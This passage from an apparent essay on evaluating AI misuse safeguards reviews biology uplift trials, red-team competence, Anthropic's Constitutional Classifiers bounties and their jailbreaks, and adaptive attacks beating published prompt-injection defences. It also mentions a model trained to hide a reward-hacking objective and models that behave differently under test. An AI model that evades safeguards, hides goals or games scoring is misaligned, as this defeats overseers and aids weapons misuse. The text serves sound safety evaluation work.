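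The task is a stand-in as well as the participant. Participants can't do the dangerous task itself, so they do a safer one that needs similar skills. Researchers then have to show that performance on the safer task predicts performance on the dangerous one.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that represent skills needed to produce a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

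The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but with so few successes the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have substantially lowered or raised the chance of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had completed the core tasks.

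The AI group did get further. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI reached the step. They also finished one basic task about six days sooner. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling equipment is easier to learn by watching someone. Over the weeks, people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it grew less convinced.

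The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed an effect that many people would consider serious. It is more informative about very large effects, since a fivefold increase lies well outside both intervals.

### Digital tasks and newer models

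The same generation of models made a much bigger difference in work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave biology novices eight sets of questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of the 57 participants did most of the written work. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

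That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio would be nearer 3.5. This is still a large effect. The novices beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The models often did better alone than with a novice, as in the medical trial. The researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper for one set of tasks, and only that set showed no benefit. This suggests that much of the models' value there was in finding the paper.

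*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. That fits the evidence, but the laboratory trial had too little statistical power to show how large the difference is.

Later trials have used newer models, but only for planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes a large trial by Amazon and Nemesys Insights covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Non-experts wrote plans with or without a model, and specialists graded them without knowing which plans had been written with one. The model's instructions were sometimes as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological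 weapons.

One part of that design probably exaggerates the effect. Some participants wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. No group revised without the model, so some of the improvement may come from the extra day of work.

In November the AI company Reflection released its Beam model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared Beam with an existing model, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet. The result was not statistically significant, and the company says its laboratory trials are at an early stage. Comparing a new model with an old one is a reasonable way to measure what the new release adds. But if five releases in a row each made novices 1.3 times as successful, each release might look harmless even though together they would make novices 3.7 times as successful.

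Trials also struggle to keep up with new models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published one organiser's reflections on the Active Site trial, which cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running. The organiser proposes a large trial about every six months, with cheaper tests in between, and safeguards that a company can tighten if the results are worrying. Tightening safeguards later wouldn't work for a model that the company can't withdraw after release. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies had to act without firm results in 2025, adding safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

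### The paid novice and the real one

A recruited novice may know as little biology as a low-skilled misuser but differs in other ways, some of which raise the test result while others lower it.

| How the trial differs from real misuse | Effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| Participants are paid and have no wish to cause harm | Probably too low, because they have less reason to keep trying |
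| They have weeks, and can't study or ask for help outside the sessions | Too low |
| They have little practice in using AI models | Too low for the group with AI |
| They have no reason to learn jailbreaks | Too low for the group with AI, if safeguards are on |
| The researchers switch safeguards off | Too high for the product as released |
| The researchers supply a laboratory and materials, and nobody has to hide | Too high |
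| Many participants are science students | Too high for complete beginners |

Persistence is less clear than the table suggests. Active Site paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions. Many angry people who fantasise about an attack would give up much sooner. The trial may therefore overstate what the typical would-be misuser achieves and understate what the most determined ones, who matter more, achieve. Amazon's trial gave each participant a character with a life story and a path to radicalisation. That may help participants imagine an attacker's choices, but it can't give them an attacker's willingness to spend a year on the attack.

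Practice with AI is probably the most important difference between the participants and the misusers they represent. Active Site's participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture, though doing so might have helped them find out what had gone wrong. A misuser could practise every evening for months. METR's organiser says this is one reason such trials may underestimate a model's real-world capability, and adds that other people may later build tools that make the same model more useful.

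Jailbreaks affected the two big biology trials differently. Active Site's models ran without safety classifiers, so its participants had less need to jailbreak them, and the result applies to a misuser who has already got past the classifiers. In the digital trial, 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. This is alarming if it is typical, but some participants had experience in testing AI models, and some may have had difficulties they didn't mention. Developers have strengthened their safeguards since then.

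Low success rates in both groups also don't show that a trial underestimates uplift, the difference between those rates. Extra time or determination would help both groups. People with only the internet might catch up, in which case a short trial overstates uplift, or people with AI might build on their early progress and finish more often, in which case it understates uplift. The effect of inexperience with the models is easier to judge, because it holds back only the group with AI and so makes uplift look smaller than it would be for a practised user.

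### Which logic applies to which claim

As with an aircraft flown by a test pilot, a claim that a model will help its users has to hold for people unlike the tester, such as the patient who forgets a symptom or the customer whose dialect the agent handles badly. Good results with complete case descriptions, exam questions or cooperative simulated users don't prove it. This also applies to a claim that a chatbot won't lead vulnerable people into bad decisions, although experts may be better than those people at noticing that something is wrong.

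As with expert attackers, the claim that novices can't use a model to cause a catastrophe depends on the most capable and persistent person in the threat model. A trial in which paid students fail therefore supports the claim less than the trial's size suggests.

Uplift fits neither pattern neatly, because more skilled people are more likely to succeed but don't necessarily gain more from AI. Suppose that a model raises the success rate of beginners from 5% to 6%, of people with some training from 20% to 50%, and of experts from 90% to 93%. Trials with only beginners or only experts would find almost no uplift, even though the model had made the middle group far more dangerous. Researchers therefore have to test each skill level that worries them. METR's organiser expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder, since experts are difficult to recruit and it is unclear how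 to score work that nobody has done before.

In both the medical and laboratory trials, people failed to get the help that the models could provide. This was bad news for patients but reassuring about weapons. Developers are trying to make their models easier for untrained people to use. If they succeed, patients will get better advice, but novices in a laboratory will probably get better help too, including any who are trying to make weapons.

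## Competence: could the red team have found the flaw?

Uplift trials don't show whether a model's safeguards work. The usual evidence for that is a red team that tried to get past them and failed, but the team may have failed because the safeguards are good or because it wasn't skilled enough. To judge which, a developer has to know how likely that team was to break an unsafe system.

### Three kinds of competence

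A red-teamer needs access to the system under test and three kinds of expertise: knowledge of the field in which harm could occur, skill at attacking AI systems, and knowledge of that particular system. People learn these in different places, so few testers have all three.

Suppose a chemistry professor tests whether a model will help with chemical weapons. She knows where a beginner would get stuck, and she can tell a correct answer from one that only sounds confident. But she has never tried to bypass a safeguard, so when the model refuses, she rewords the question twice, gives up and reports that the model is safe. An experienced jailbreaker would keep going, but might count a useless recipe as a success. Neither knows where the company has installed its filters, though one of its engineers could explain this in a few minutes.

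A developer can supply some of the knowledge its testers lack. Clymer and colleagues describe three ways to score a red team, which differ in how much chemistry or biology the testers need to know. In the most realistic, testers don't know the right answer and are penalized heavily for submitting a wrong one, since a novice who followed bad instructions would lose time. A more lenient version drops the penalty. In the easiest, testers know the answer beforehand and only have to get the model to produce it. This last version removes the need for expertise in chemistry or biology, but it doesn't help a tester who can't get past a refusal.

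Clymer and colleagues' safety case requires red-team members to be more competent "on average" than individual novices. That suits their method, which estimates the total harm to expect from many novices. But the requirement is too weak to support a claim that no novice will get through, because that depends on the most competent novice.

### What a failed attack is worth

Kaur gives a formula for how far a failed attack should change a developer's mind. Let q1 be the chance that the team breaks an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If the team fails, the odds that the system is unsafe change as follows:

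new odds = old odds × (1 − q1) / (1 − q0)

The top of the fraction is the chance that this team would fail against an unsafe system, and the bottom is the chance that it would fail against an acceptable one. If the two are nearly equal, the failure is weak evidence of which kind of system the team faced.

Suppose the developer starts with a 50% chance that the system is unsafe, or odds of 1 to 1. If a weak team with a q1 of 0.2 and a q0 of 0.05 reports no flaw, that multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84. The probability falls only to 0.84/1.84, or about 46%, so the developer has learned almost nothing. If a strong team with a q1 of 0.9 and a q0 of 0.1 reports no flaw, that multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.9, and the probability falls to 10%.

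| q1: chance of breaking an unsafe system | q0: chance of breaking an acceptable system | Multiplier after a failed attack | Chance that the system is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% |

The last two rows illustrate Kaur's argument against judging red teams by how often they succeed. If a team breaks nine systems in ten, and breaks acceptable systems as often as unacceptable ones, its failure to break a system is luck and is no evidence that the system is acceptable.

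The acceptable probability that a model is unsafe depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should therefore allow the release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are no higher than 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, reaching that threshold would take three independent failures to find a flaw by the strong team, or 27 by the weak team.

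### One campaign is one trial

Each of those repeated failures has to be a whole campaign, since Kaur counts a series of prompts that build on one another as a single trial. If the tester starts with a wrong idea about where the weakness lies, every prompt may be based on it. A second trial requires starting again with a different person, or at least a different starting point, and no shared notes.

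Counting prompts instead can greatly understate the risk. If the weak team sent 100 prompts, someone who treated each as a separate trial with the same q1 and q0 would multiply the odds by 0.84 a hundred times. They would put the chance that the system is unsafe at about one in 30 million, when the correct figure is 46%.

### Trying the team on a system known to be unsafe

Kaur recommends estimating q1 by having the team first try its methods on a positive control, a system known to be unsafe. If ten independent teams attack it and nine succeed, q1 is about 0.9. A developer can't get this estimate from the testers' CVs. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build models suitable as positive controls but almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against them, and without that number nobody can judge how much a failed attack shows.

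*AuditBench* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its work was scored, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three of the teams found the objective without knowing in advance what it was. They were looking for a hidden motive rather than trying to break a safeguard, but the same reasoning applies. The result suggests a q1 of 0.75, but with so few teams the 95% interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.99, which covers both the weak team and the strong one in the table.

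The planted fault also has to be hard enough to find. *AuditBench* warns that a model that confesses its bad behaviour is trivial to catch and a poor imitation of one that conceals it. If the test used confessing models, a team that could catch no other kind would look far more competent than it is. For the same reason, a company that wanted to measure its jailbreakers' skill would have to give them a safeguard with a subtle flaw rather than switch the filters off.

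A control can also mislead if the real model behaves differently when it detects a test and the reference model doesn't. The team's record on the reference model will then overstate its chances of finding a flaw in the real one. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use. The problem matters more when the team is looking for hidden motives than when it is testing filters, because filters have no motives.

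The other number, q0, is even harder to find. Kaur points out that measuring it requires a model that is in fact acceptable, and it is difficult to be sure of having one. q0 also depends on what "acceptable" means, which has to be secure against the attackers in the threat model. If it meant that nobody could break the system, q0 would be just the rate of false alarms, such as a grader counting a useless answer as dangerous. But probably no system would meet that standard, since the AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, and the test would then have nothing to decide. Under the threat-model definition, a red team much stronger than the expected attackers will break some acceptable systems, so q0 may be substantial.

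When nobody knows q0, Kaur suggests using an upper limit for it, which can only understate the evidence. If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is surely no more than 0.5, a failed attack multiplies the odds by at most 0.1/0.5. That still brings a 50% chance down to 17% or less.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The fullest published record of human red-teaming concerns a set of Anthropic filters called Constitutional Classifiers. To build them, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden topics, had AI models generate many examples of each, and trained two classifiers on the examples (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). One classifier checks what the user sends, and the other checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

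Anthropic tested a prototype by running a bug bounty through HackerOne. About 800 people applied, and the company invited 405 based on their available time, red-teaming experience and ethical judgement. Those invited included professors, professional red-teamers and keen beginners. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active participants, meaning that they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

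The testers had to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. Anthropic explained how the system was built, which gave them some knowledge of the target. After a first submission, it also told them which answers had passed and let them try once more, so they had much less need to judge the science themselves. The exercise therefore mostly tested their skill in attacking AI.

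Sharma and colleagues used usage logs and the testers' own estimates to put the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that this may be too high because some of the hours were self-reported. Anthropic paid out $95,000, including almost $3,000 for answering surveys about hours.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports reached that level on more than six questions. No report matched the unprotected model's full detail on more than five questions, and the best tester matched it on six across all their reports. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so some of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest.

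One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a mistake in how engineers had connected the classifier to the model, which let through up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the classifier had triggered. Sharma and colleagues did not count it against the classifiers. That is fair if the question is whether the classifiers work. But an attacker can exploit a fault in any component, and the safeguards would have failed if the company had released the system in that state.

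The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, because a partial one would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues defend the goal by arguing that a novice needs reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. That is a good argument about novices, but it is weaker for a trained chemist who is missing two steps out of ten. The pass therefore covers a narrower group of attackers than "no universal jailbreak" might suggest.

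The prototype was also so strict that it would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The company then built a version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and did well in automated tests, but the bounty's participants had never attacked that version.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a classifier-protected model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's own account, reports that 339 people held more than 300,000 exchanges with the model in about 3,700 combined hours. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants did on the sixth and seventh days, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. A second had a borderline case, which required feeding in parts of the answer and making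 some changes between questions. On the third day Anthropic had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

The public may not have been more skilled than the invited testers, because the questions were different and the setting was easier in some ways. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers, against which those 3,700 hours of human effort had produced one full success.

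### The sequel, and a pass that experts overturned

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested four later versions, mostly with the same bounty procedure. The first used the old two-classifier design. The second used one classifier that judged the answer together with the question. To save money, the third had a cheap classifier screen every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the newest, the first screen used signals from inside the model as it wrote.

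They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak gets answers to all eight.

| System | Requests from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old two-classifier design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Question and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
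| Cheap screen, then better classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Newest system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The third system passed under the rule that Anthropic applied to Fable 5. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. This is the clearest case in the record of better testers overturning a pass, because only the attackers had changed.

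It also provides an accidental positive control. Three of these four systems are now known to have a universal jailbreak, and the bounty found it in two of the three. That would put q1 for a bounty of this size at about two-thirds. The true figure is probably lower, because those two systems are counted only because the bounty broke them. It missed the jailbreak in the third system, which outsiders proved breakable. Even with a q1 of two-thirds and no false alarms, a bounty that found nothing would lower a 50% chance that a universal jailbreak exists only to 25%.

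Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found no universal jailbreak. That result looks just like the one that experts overturned. Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether the same experts attacked the newest system. They rely mainly on a drop in the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, from 0.019 per thousand requests for the old design to 0.005 for the newest.

Comparing versions is a good idea because it needs no exact value for q1, but the numbers are small. At the old design's rate, 198,000 requests would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the third system's rate, they would have produced one or none about half the time. These calculations treat requests as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. On the other hand, testers of the last two systems had practice questions,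 marking schemes and a larger top prize, so they probably had a better chance of finding a flaw than earlier testers did. The newest system is probably stronger than the old design, but the bounty gives little reason to think it is stronger than the one the experts broke.

### Twelve defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers who invent a defence usually also choose the attacks used to test it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, whose team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system reads for its user, such as an email.

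Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, typically after tests with a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack program given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, gave them plenty of computing power, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Against one defence, the success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96%. A filter that held up better than most still let 71% of attacks through.

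Their data also show how leaving out a positive control can mislead a researcher. In one set of prompt-injection tests, a standard fixed attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence installed. A researcher who added a defence and measured a 0% success rate would have learned nothing about the defence, because q1 for that attack was close to zero. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model, and between 47% and 81% of the time with various defences in place. Some of the defences therefore helped, but far less than a 0% success rate would imply.

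The attacker's knowledge of the target also mattered. One defence depended on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. The adaptive attack got past the defence 76% of the time without that knowledge, and 95% of the time when Nasr and colleagues supplied the full design.

They also held an online competition with over 500 people, who didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. In the 29 cases that allow a comparison, at least one person succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. People did better partly because many of them tried each case, while the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 cases. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

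In some of the challenges, fewer than 1% of submissions worked. Nasr and colleagues suggest that most submissions may have come from beginners and people guessing repeatedly. The average entrant was therefore a poor guide to what the best could do, so developers have reason to report their strongest tester's result as well as the team's overall success rate.

### When testers have more access than attackers

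A developer can reply, with some force, that these experiments exaggerate the danger because real attackers work under worse conditions. The UK AI Security Institute notes that its automated attack took months of research and ran on accounts exempt from bans. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help. The institute adds that Constitutional Classifiers are designed to stop people with less skill and possibly less time. In Anthropic's public demonstration, entrants learned at once from a grading program whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try it out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have repaired them in normal service. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters automatically, they gave the attack program the filter's own confidence score.

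A break achieved with such help shows only that someone with the same help could do it. If the threat model includes no such attacker, the system may still be acceptable. But participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition succeeded with very little information, so extra access can't explain all of these failures.

A passed test is stronger evidence for the developer's safeguards if the red team had extra access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests telling the team exactly how the safeguards work, or relaxing the filters. If the team still fails, an outsider facing the stricter filters should find the task harder.

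In Kaur's terms, more access raises both q1 and q0, and a pass becomes more convincing only if the chance of missing a real flaw falls by a larger factor than the chance that an acceptable system survives. Suppose that with ordinary access a team has a q1 of 0.5 and a q0 of 0.05. If its attack fails, a 50% chance that the system is unsafe falls to about 34%. With the design documents, q1 might rise to 0.9 and q0 to 0.3, and a failed attack would then lower the chance to about 13%. But a successful attack would raise it only to 75%, compared with 91% under ordinary access. If the team had so much help that q1 was 0.95 and q0 was 0.9, a failed attack would lower the chance to about 33%, nearly the same as under ordinary access, and a successful one would raise it only to about 51%.

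Testers also need the skills to use the access they are given. Full documentation of the filters would not have helped the chemistry professor who gave up after two refusals, and a jailbreaker who knows no chemistry would not learn it from having an account that can't be banned. Criminals may also have advantages that no company can give its testers. Clymer and colleagues want a separate team to try to get round account bans and identity checks, but they rely on expert judgement for methods that would be illegal to test.

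## Effort: how long, how many attempts and at what cost

A skilled red team with good access can still miss a flaw if it stops too early. When Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, the participants in its bounty had spent an estimated 1,000 hours looking. The result is reassuring only if 1,000 hours is long compared with the time such people usually need, and with the time attackers will spend after release.

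### Hours, requests, money and days

Testers can measure the effort behind an attack by the hours they work, the requests they send to the model, the money they spend or the days that pass. An attack often rates high on one of these measures and low on another. The Star described an AI Security Institute attack that used thousands of automated prompts but little human work, since it took only four experts.

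The 100,000 attempts in the Fable 5 bounty averaged one every 36 seconds, so software probably sent many of them. Entrants in Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 spent 3,700 hours on it in one week, which would take one person working 40 hours a week nearly two years.

The most useful measure of effort depends on what limits the attacker. Money matters most for an attacker who has little of it, and the number of requests matters if the company closes accounts that send too many suspicious ones. Expert hours matter if very few people have the necessary skill. Calendar time matters to the developer, who may notice an attack and repair the flaw before the attacker succeeds.

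### Effort in place of operating time

Engineers describe a machine's reliability as the chance that it will run for a given time without failing. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether security could be measured in a similar way. Security ratings at the time were based on how carefully a system's makers had designed and built it. A higher rating did not guarantee that the system would resist attack better.

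Operating time is a poor measure of security because a system can run forever without a breach if nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues proposed replacing time with the attacker's effort, which would include money, hours, ability and experience. Effort can include practice that the attacker does on a different system, out of sight of the target's owner. It also covers bribery, which may take almost no time but is more likely to work if the bribe is large.

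If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the chance that the system survives an effort of e is:

R(e) = P(E > e)

If R(100) is 0.9, for example, the system has a 90% chance of surviving 100 units of effort. The owner also has to know how quickly attackers will spend that effort to work out how long the system will last in months or years. Littlewood and colleagues left this rate aside because it is hard to find and varies with the system's surroundings. AI developers have the same difficulty. A red team can help them estimate how much effort a break takes, but not how much effort strangers will make after release.

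Effort also proved difficult to measure. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) described two experiments on the problem in *Towards operational measures of computer security*. A later thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective*, called effort a "rather complex" variable because it would have to combine education, skill and experience. There is no agreed way to convert education, such as a chemistry degree, into hours or dollars. When researchers at LAAS, a French laboratory, planned to collect and analyse data on real attacks, they said they did not expect to get plausible attack rates or effort distributions.

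A more practical approach is to estimate the time separately for each skill level. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) did this for computer systems, using the attacker's skill and the system's known vulnerabilities to estimate how long a break-in would take. An AI developer could likewise report beginners' hours and experts' hours separately.

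### 3,000 hours without a break

The simplest assumption about effort is that every hour of attack has the same small chance of success, whatever happened in earlier hours. If the rate is λ breaks per hour, the chance of getting through T hours without one is:

P(no break in T hours) = e^(−λT)

Suppose a red team spends 3,000 hours attacking a model and never breaks it. If the true rate were one break per 1,000 hours, the chance of seeing no breaks would be e^(−3), or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be smaller. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about one break per 1,000 hours.

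After release, attackers spend another 10,000 hours on the model. At one break per 1,000 hours, they would find about ten. They could finish quickly, since 50,000 people would need only 12 minutes each.

Ten is only an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. If we start by treating every rate as equally likely, then after 3,000 hours without a break we would expect about three breaks in the next 10,000 hours, with a 77% chance of at least one.

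More testing lowers the limit slowly. The red team would need 30,000 clean hours to reduce it from ten breaks to one. It would need about 584,000, a year's work for nearly 300 people, to be 95% confident that the chance of even one break in 10,000 hours is below 5%.

### Why the rate doesn't stay constant

Littlewood and colleagues themselves had doubts about the constant rate. Attackers will probably try their most promising ideas first, so their chance of success per hour should fall as they run out of good ones. If so, the red team's 3,000 hours have already covered the most dangerous methods, and the next 10,000 should produce fewer than ten breaks.

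But attackers also learn from failed attempts. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of someone who guesses passwords at random and never repeats a guess. If there are 10,000 possible passwords, the first guess has one chance in 10,000 of being right. After 5,000 wrong guesses, the next has one chance in 5,000. The attacker could sell the list of wrong guesses, because it would save a buyer half the work. A red team's failures can help a later attacker in the same way if the team publishes them or its members talk about them.

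Littlewood and colleagues thought these two tendencies might cancel out, leaving a roughly constant rate, but said only experiments could show whether they did. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) used data from intrusion experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers first learn about the system and rarely succeed. They then try standard attacks and succeed far more often. After exhausting those, they have to invent new ones, and success becomes rare again. The times between breaches fitted a constant rate only during the standard-attack phase.

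This affects how a red team should divide its hours. The formula gives the same result whether 300 people spend ten hours each or three people spend 1,000 hours each. But the 300 may spend their time learning about the system and trying standard tricks, while the three have time to invent new ones. Littlewood and colleagues ask which division of effort a system's owner should fear most. For a model that already resists every well-known trick, the three persistent people are probably the greater threat, although the 300 will start with a wider variety of ideas. A developer could use both kinds of tester and report how long the most persistent ones worked.

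*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* covers every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The time to the first intrusion fitted a Pareto distribution much better than a constant rate, so the longer a computer had gone without an intrusion, the lower its risk of one the next day. Attackers using their best ideas first would produce this pattern. So would a mixture of weak and strong computers, each with its own constant rate, because the weak ones would be compromised early and mostly strong ones would remain. The study also measured time rather than effort, so it can't show whether attackers tried less hard as time went on.

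Successive intrusions on the same computer took less and less time, as expected if the first made the next one easier. Littlewood and colleagues had pointed out that some vulnerabilities let many breaches follow the first with little extra effort. A published universal jailbreak is an extreme case, where the expected number of breaks is no longer a useful estimate of the harm. If the developer repairs the flaw, the rate of breaks falls again.

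### Safes that resist for 15, 30 or 60 minutes

The makers of burglary-resistant safes avoid these problems by not predicting how often burglars will succeed. They state how long the safe withstood a particular kind of attack. The American test is ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), usually called UL 687. UL (2009) lists its classes, which combine letters for the type of attack with a number of minutes:

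| Class | Attack the safe must resist | Part attacked |
|---|---|---|
| TL-15, TL-30 | Tools | Door and front |
| TRTL-30 | Tools and cutting torches | Door and front |
| TL-15X6, TL-30X6 | Tools | Door and body |
| TRTL-15X6, TRTL-30X6, TRTL-60X6 | Tools and cutting torches | Door and body |
| TXTL-60X6 | Tools, cutting torches and explosives | Door and body |

According to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two testers attack each safe in the TL-30 test. They can use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels as well as the drills and hand tools allowed in the TL-15 test. Safe and Vault Store, a retailer, adds that the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and may take a safe apart before the test. The safe passes if, after 30 minutes, they have neither opened the door nor cut an opening of a set size through the door or front. Another retailer, Dean Safe, explains that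 the clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, so it stops when someone changes a broken drill bit. A burglar would therefore need much longer than 15 minutes to do the work of a TL-15 test.

The testers therefore have more skill, information and equipment than most burglars, so the rating is cautious, though it doesn't mean the safe is impossible to open. The owner can compare the 30 minutes with the time a guard takes to answer the alarm, and can match the rating to what is inside. A storage table from NAVFAC, the US Navy's engineering command, requires a TL-15 safe for sums between $7,500 and $50,000 and allows a TL-30 safe or a vault for larger sums.

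The American rules for storing dangerous drugs set a separate time for each method of attack. *Title 21 Sections 1301.72-1301.77* (2024) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a safe to resist forced entry for 10 man-minutes and secret entry for 30. It must also withstand 20 man-hours of manipulating the lock, and another 20 of "radiological techniques", such as X-raying it to see the mechanism. A single figure would hide the difference between forcing a safe open and manipulating its lock. Similarly, an AI company could give separate times for how long its model resisted people typing by hand and an automated attack.

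A safe weighing less than 750 pounds (340 kilograms) generally has to be bolted or cemented down, because thieves who can carry it away can take as long as they like to open it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and likewise work on it for as long as they like. The AI Security Institute notes that users of such models can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate filters, and that the developer can't repair the copies they already have. The number of hours testers spent attacking a model through the developer's own website shows very little about what those users can do.

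The comparison holds only until an attack succeeds. A burglar who has cut through one TL-30 door must do nearly all the same work again to get through the next, so a safe's rating gives the effort needed for each burglary. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it, so a red team's hours give only the effort needed for the first successful attack.

### Scoring more than the time

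The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, uses a broader measure of effort. Evaluators following its manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), rate an attack on five factors: the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to it that the attack requires. They assign each factor a value from a table and use the values to calculate the "attack potential" an attacker would need.

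The result specifies how capable an attacker the product was tested against. At one level of testing, the evaluators must show that the product resists an attacker with Moderate potential. The product fails if they find an attack that requires less than High potential. If the only attacks they find require High potential or more, it can pass, but they must list the flaws as residual vulnerabilities. The next level repeats this for an attacker with High potential.

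For AI models, the list of residual vulnerabilities is probably the most useful part of this system. If a red team needs weeks and special access to break a model, the break is still informative, even if the threat model includes only beginners. Under rules like these, the company could still release the model, but it couldn't simply report "no universal jailbreak found".

The AI Security Institute's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers shows why the five headings are better than a number of hours. The right-hand column below describes an imaginary attacker who gets a finished copy of the program:

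| | Inventing the attack | Using a finished copy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Months of research | Perhaps hours |
| Expertise | Specialists in attacking AI | Little, if the program runs by itself |
| Knowledge of the system | Anthropic's published descriptions | Almost none |
| Access | Accounts exempt from bans | Ordinary accounts, which the company may close |
| Equipment | Software that the team had to write | A copy of that software |

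The attack is the same in both columns, but its inventor needs a high attack potential, while someone using a finished copy may need only a low one. Access is no easier for the user, who will have to send many suspicious requests without losing the account. Bans therefore protect the model better against people who copy attacks than one might expect from the months of research behind the attack.

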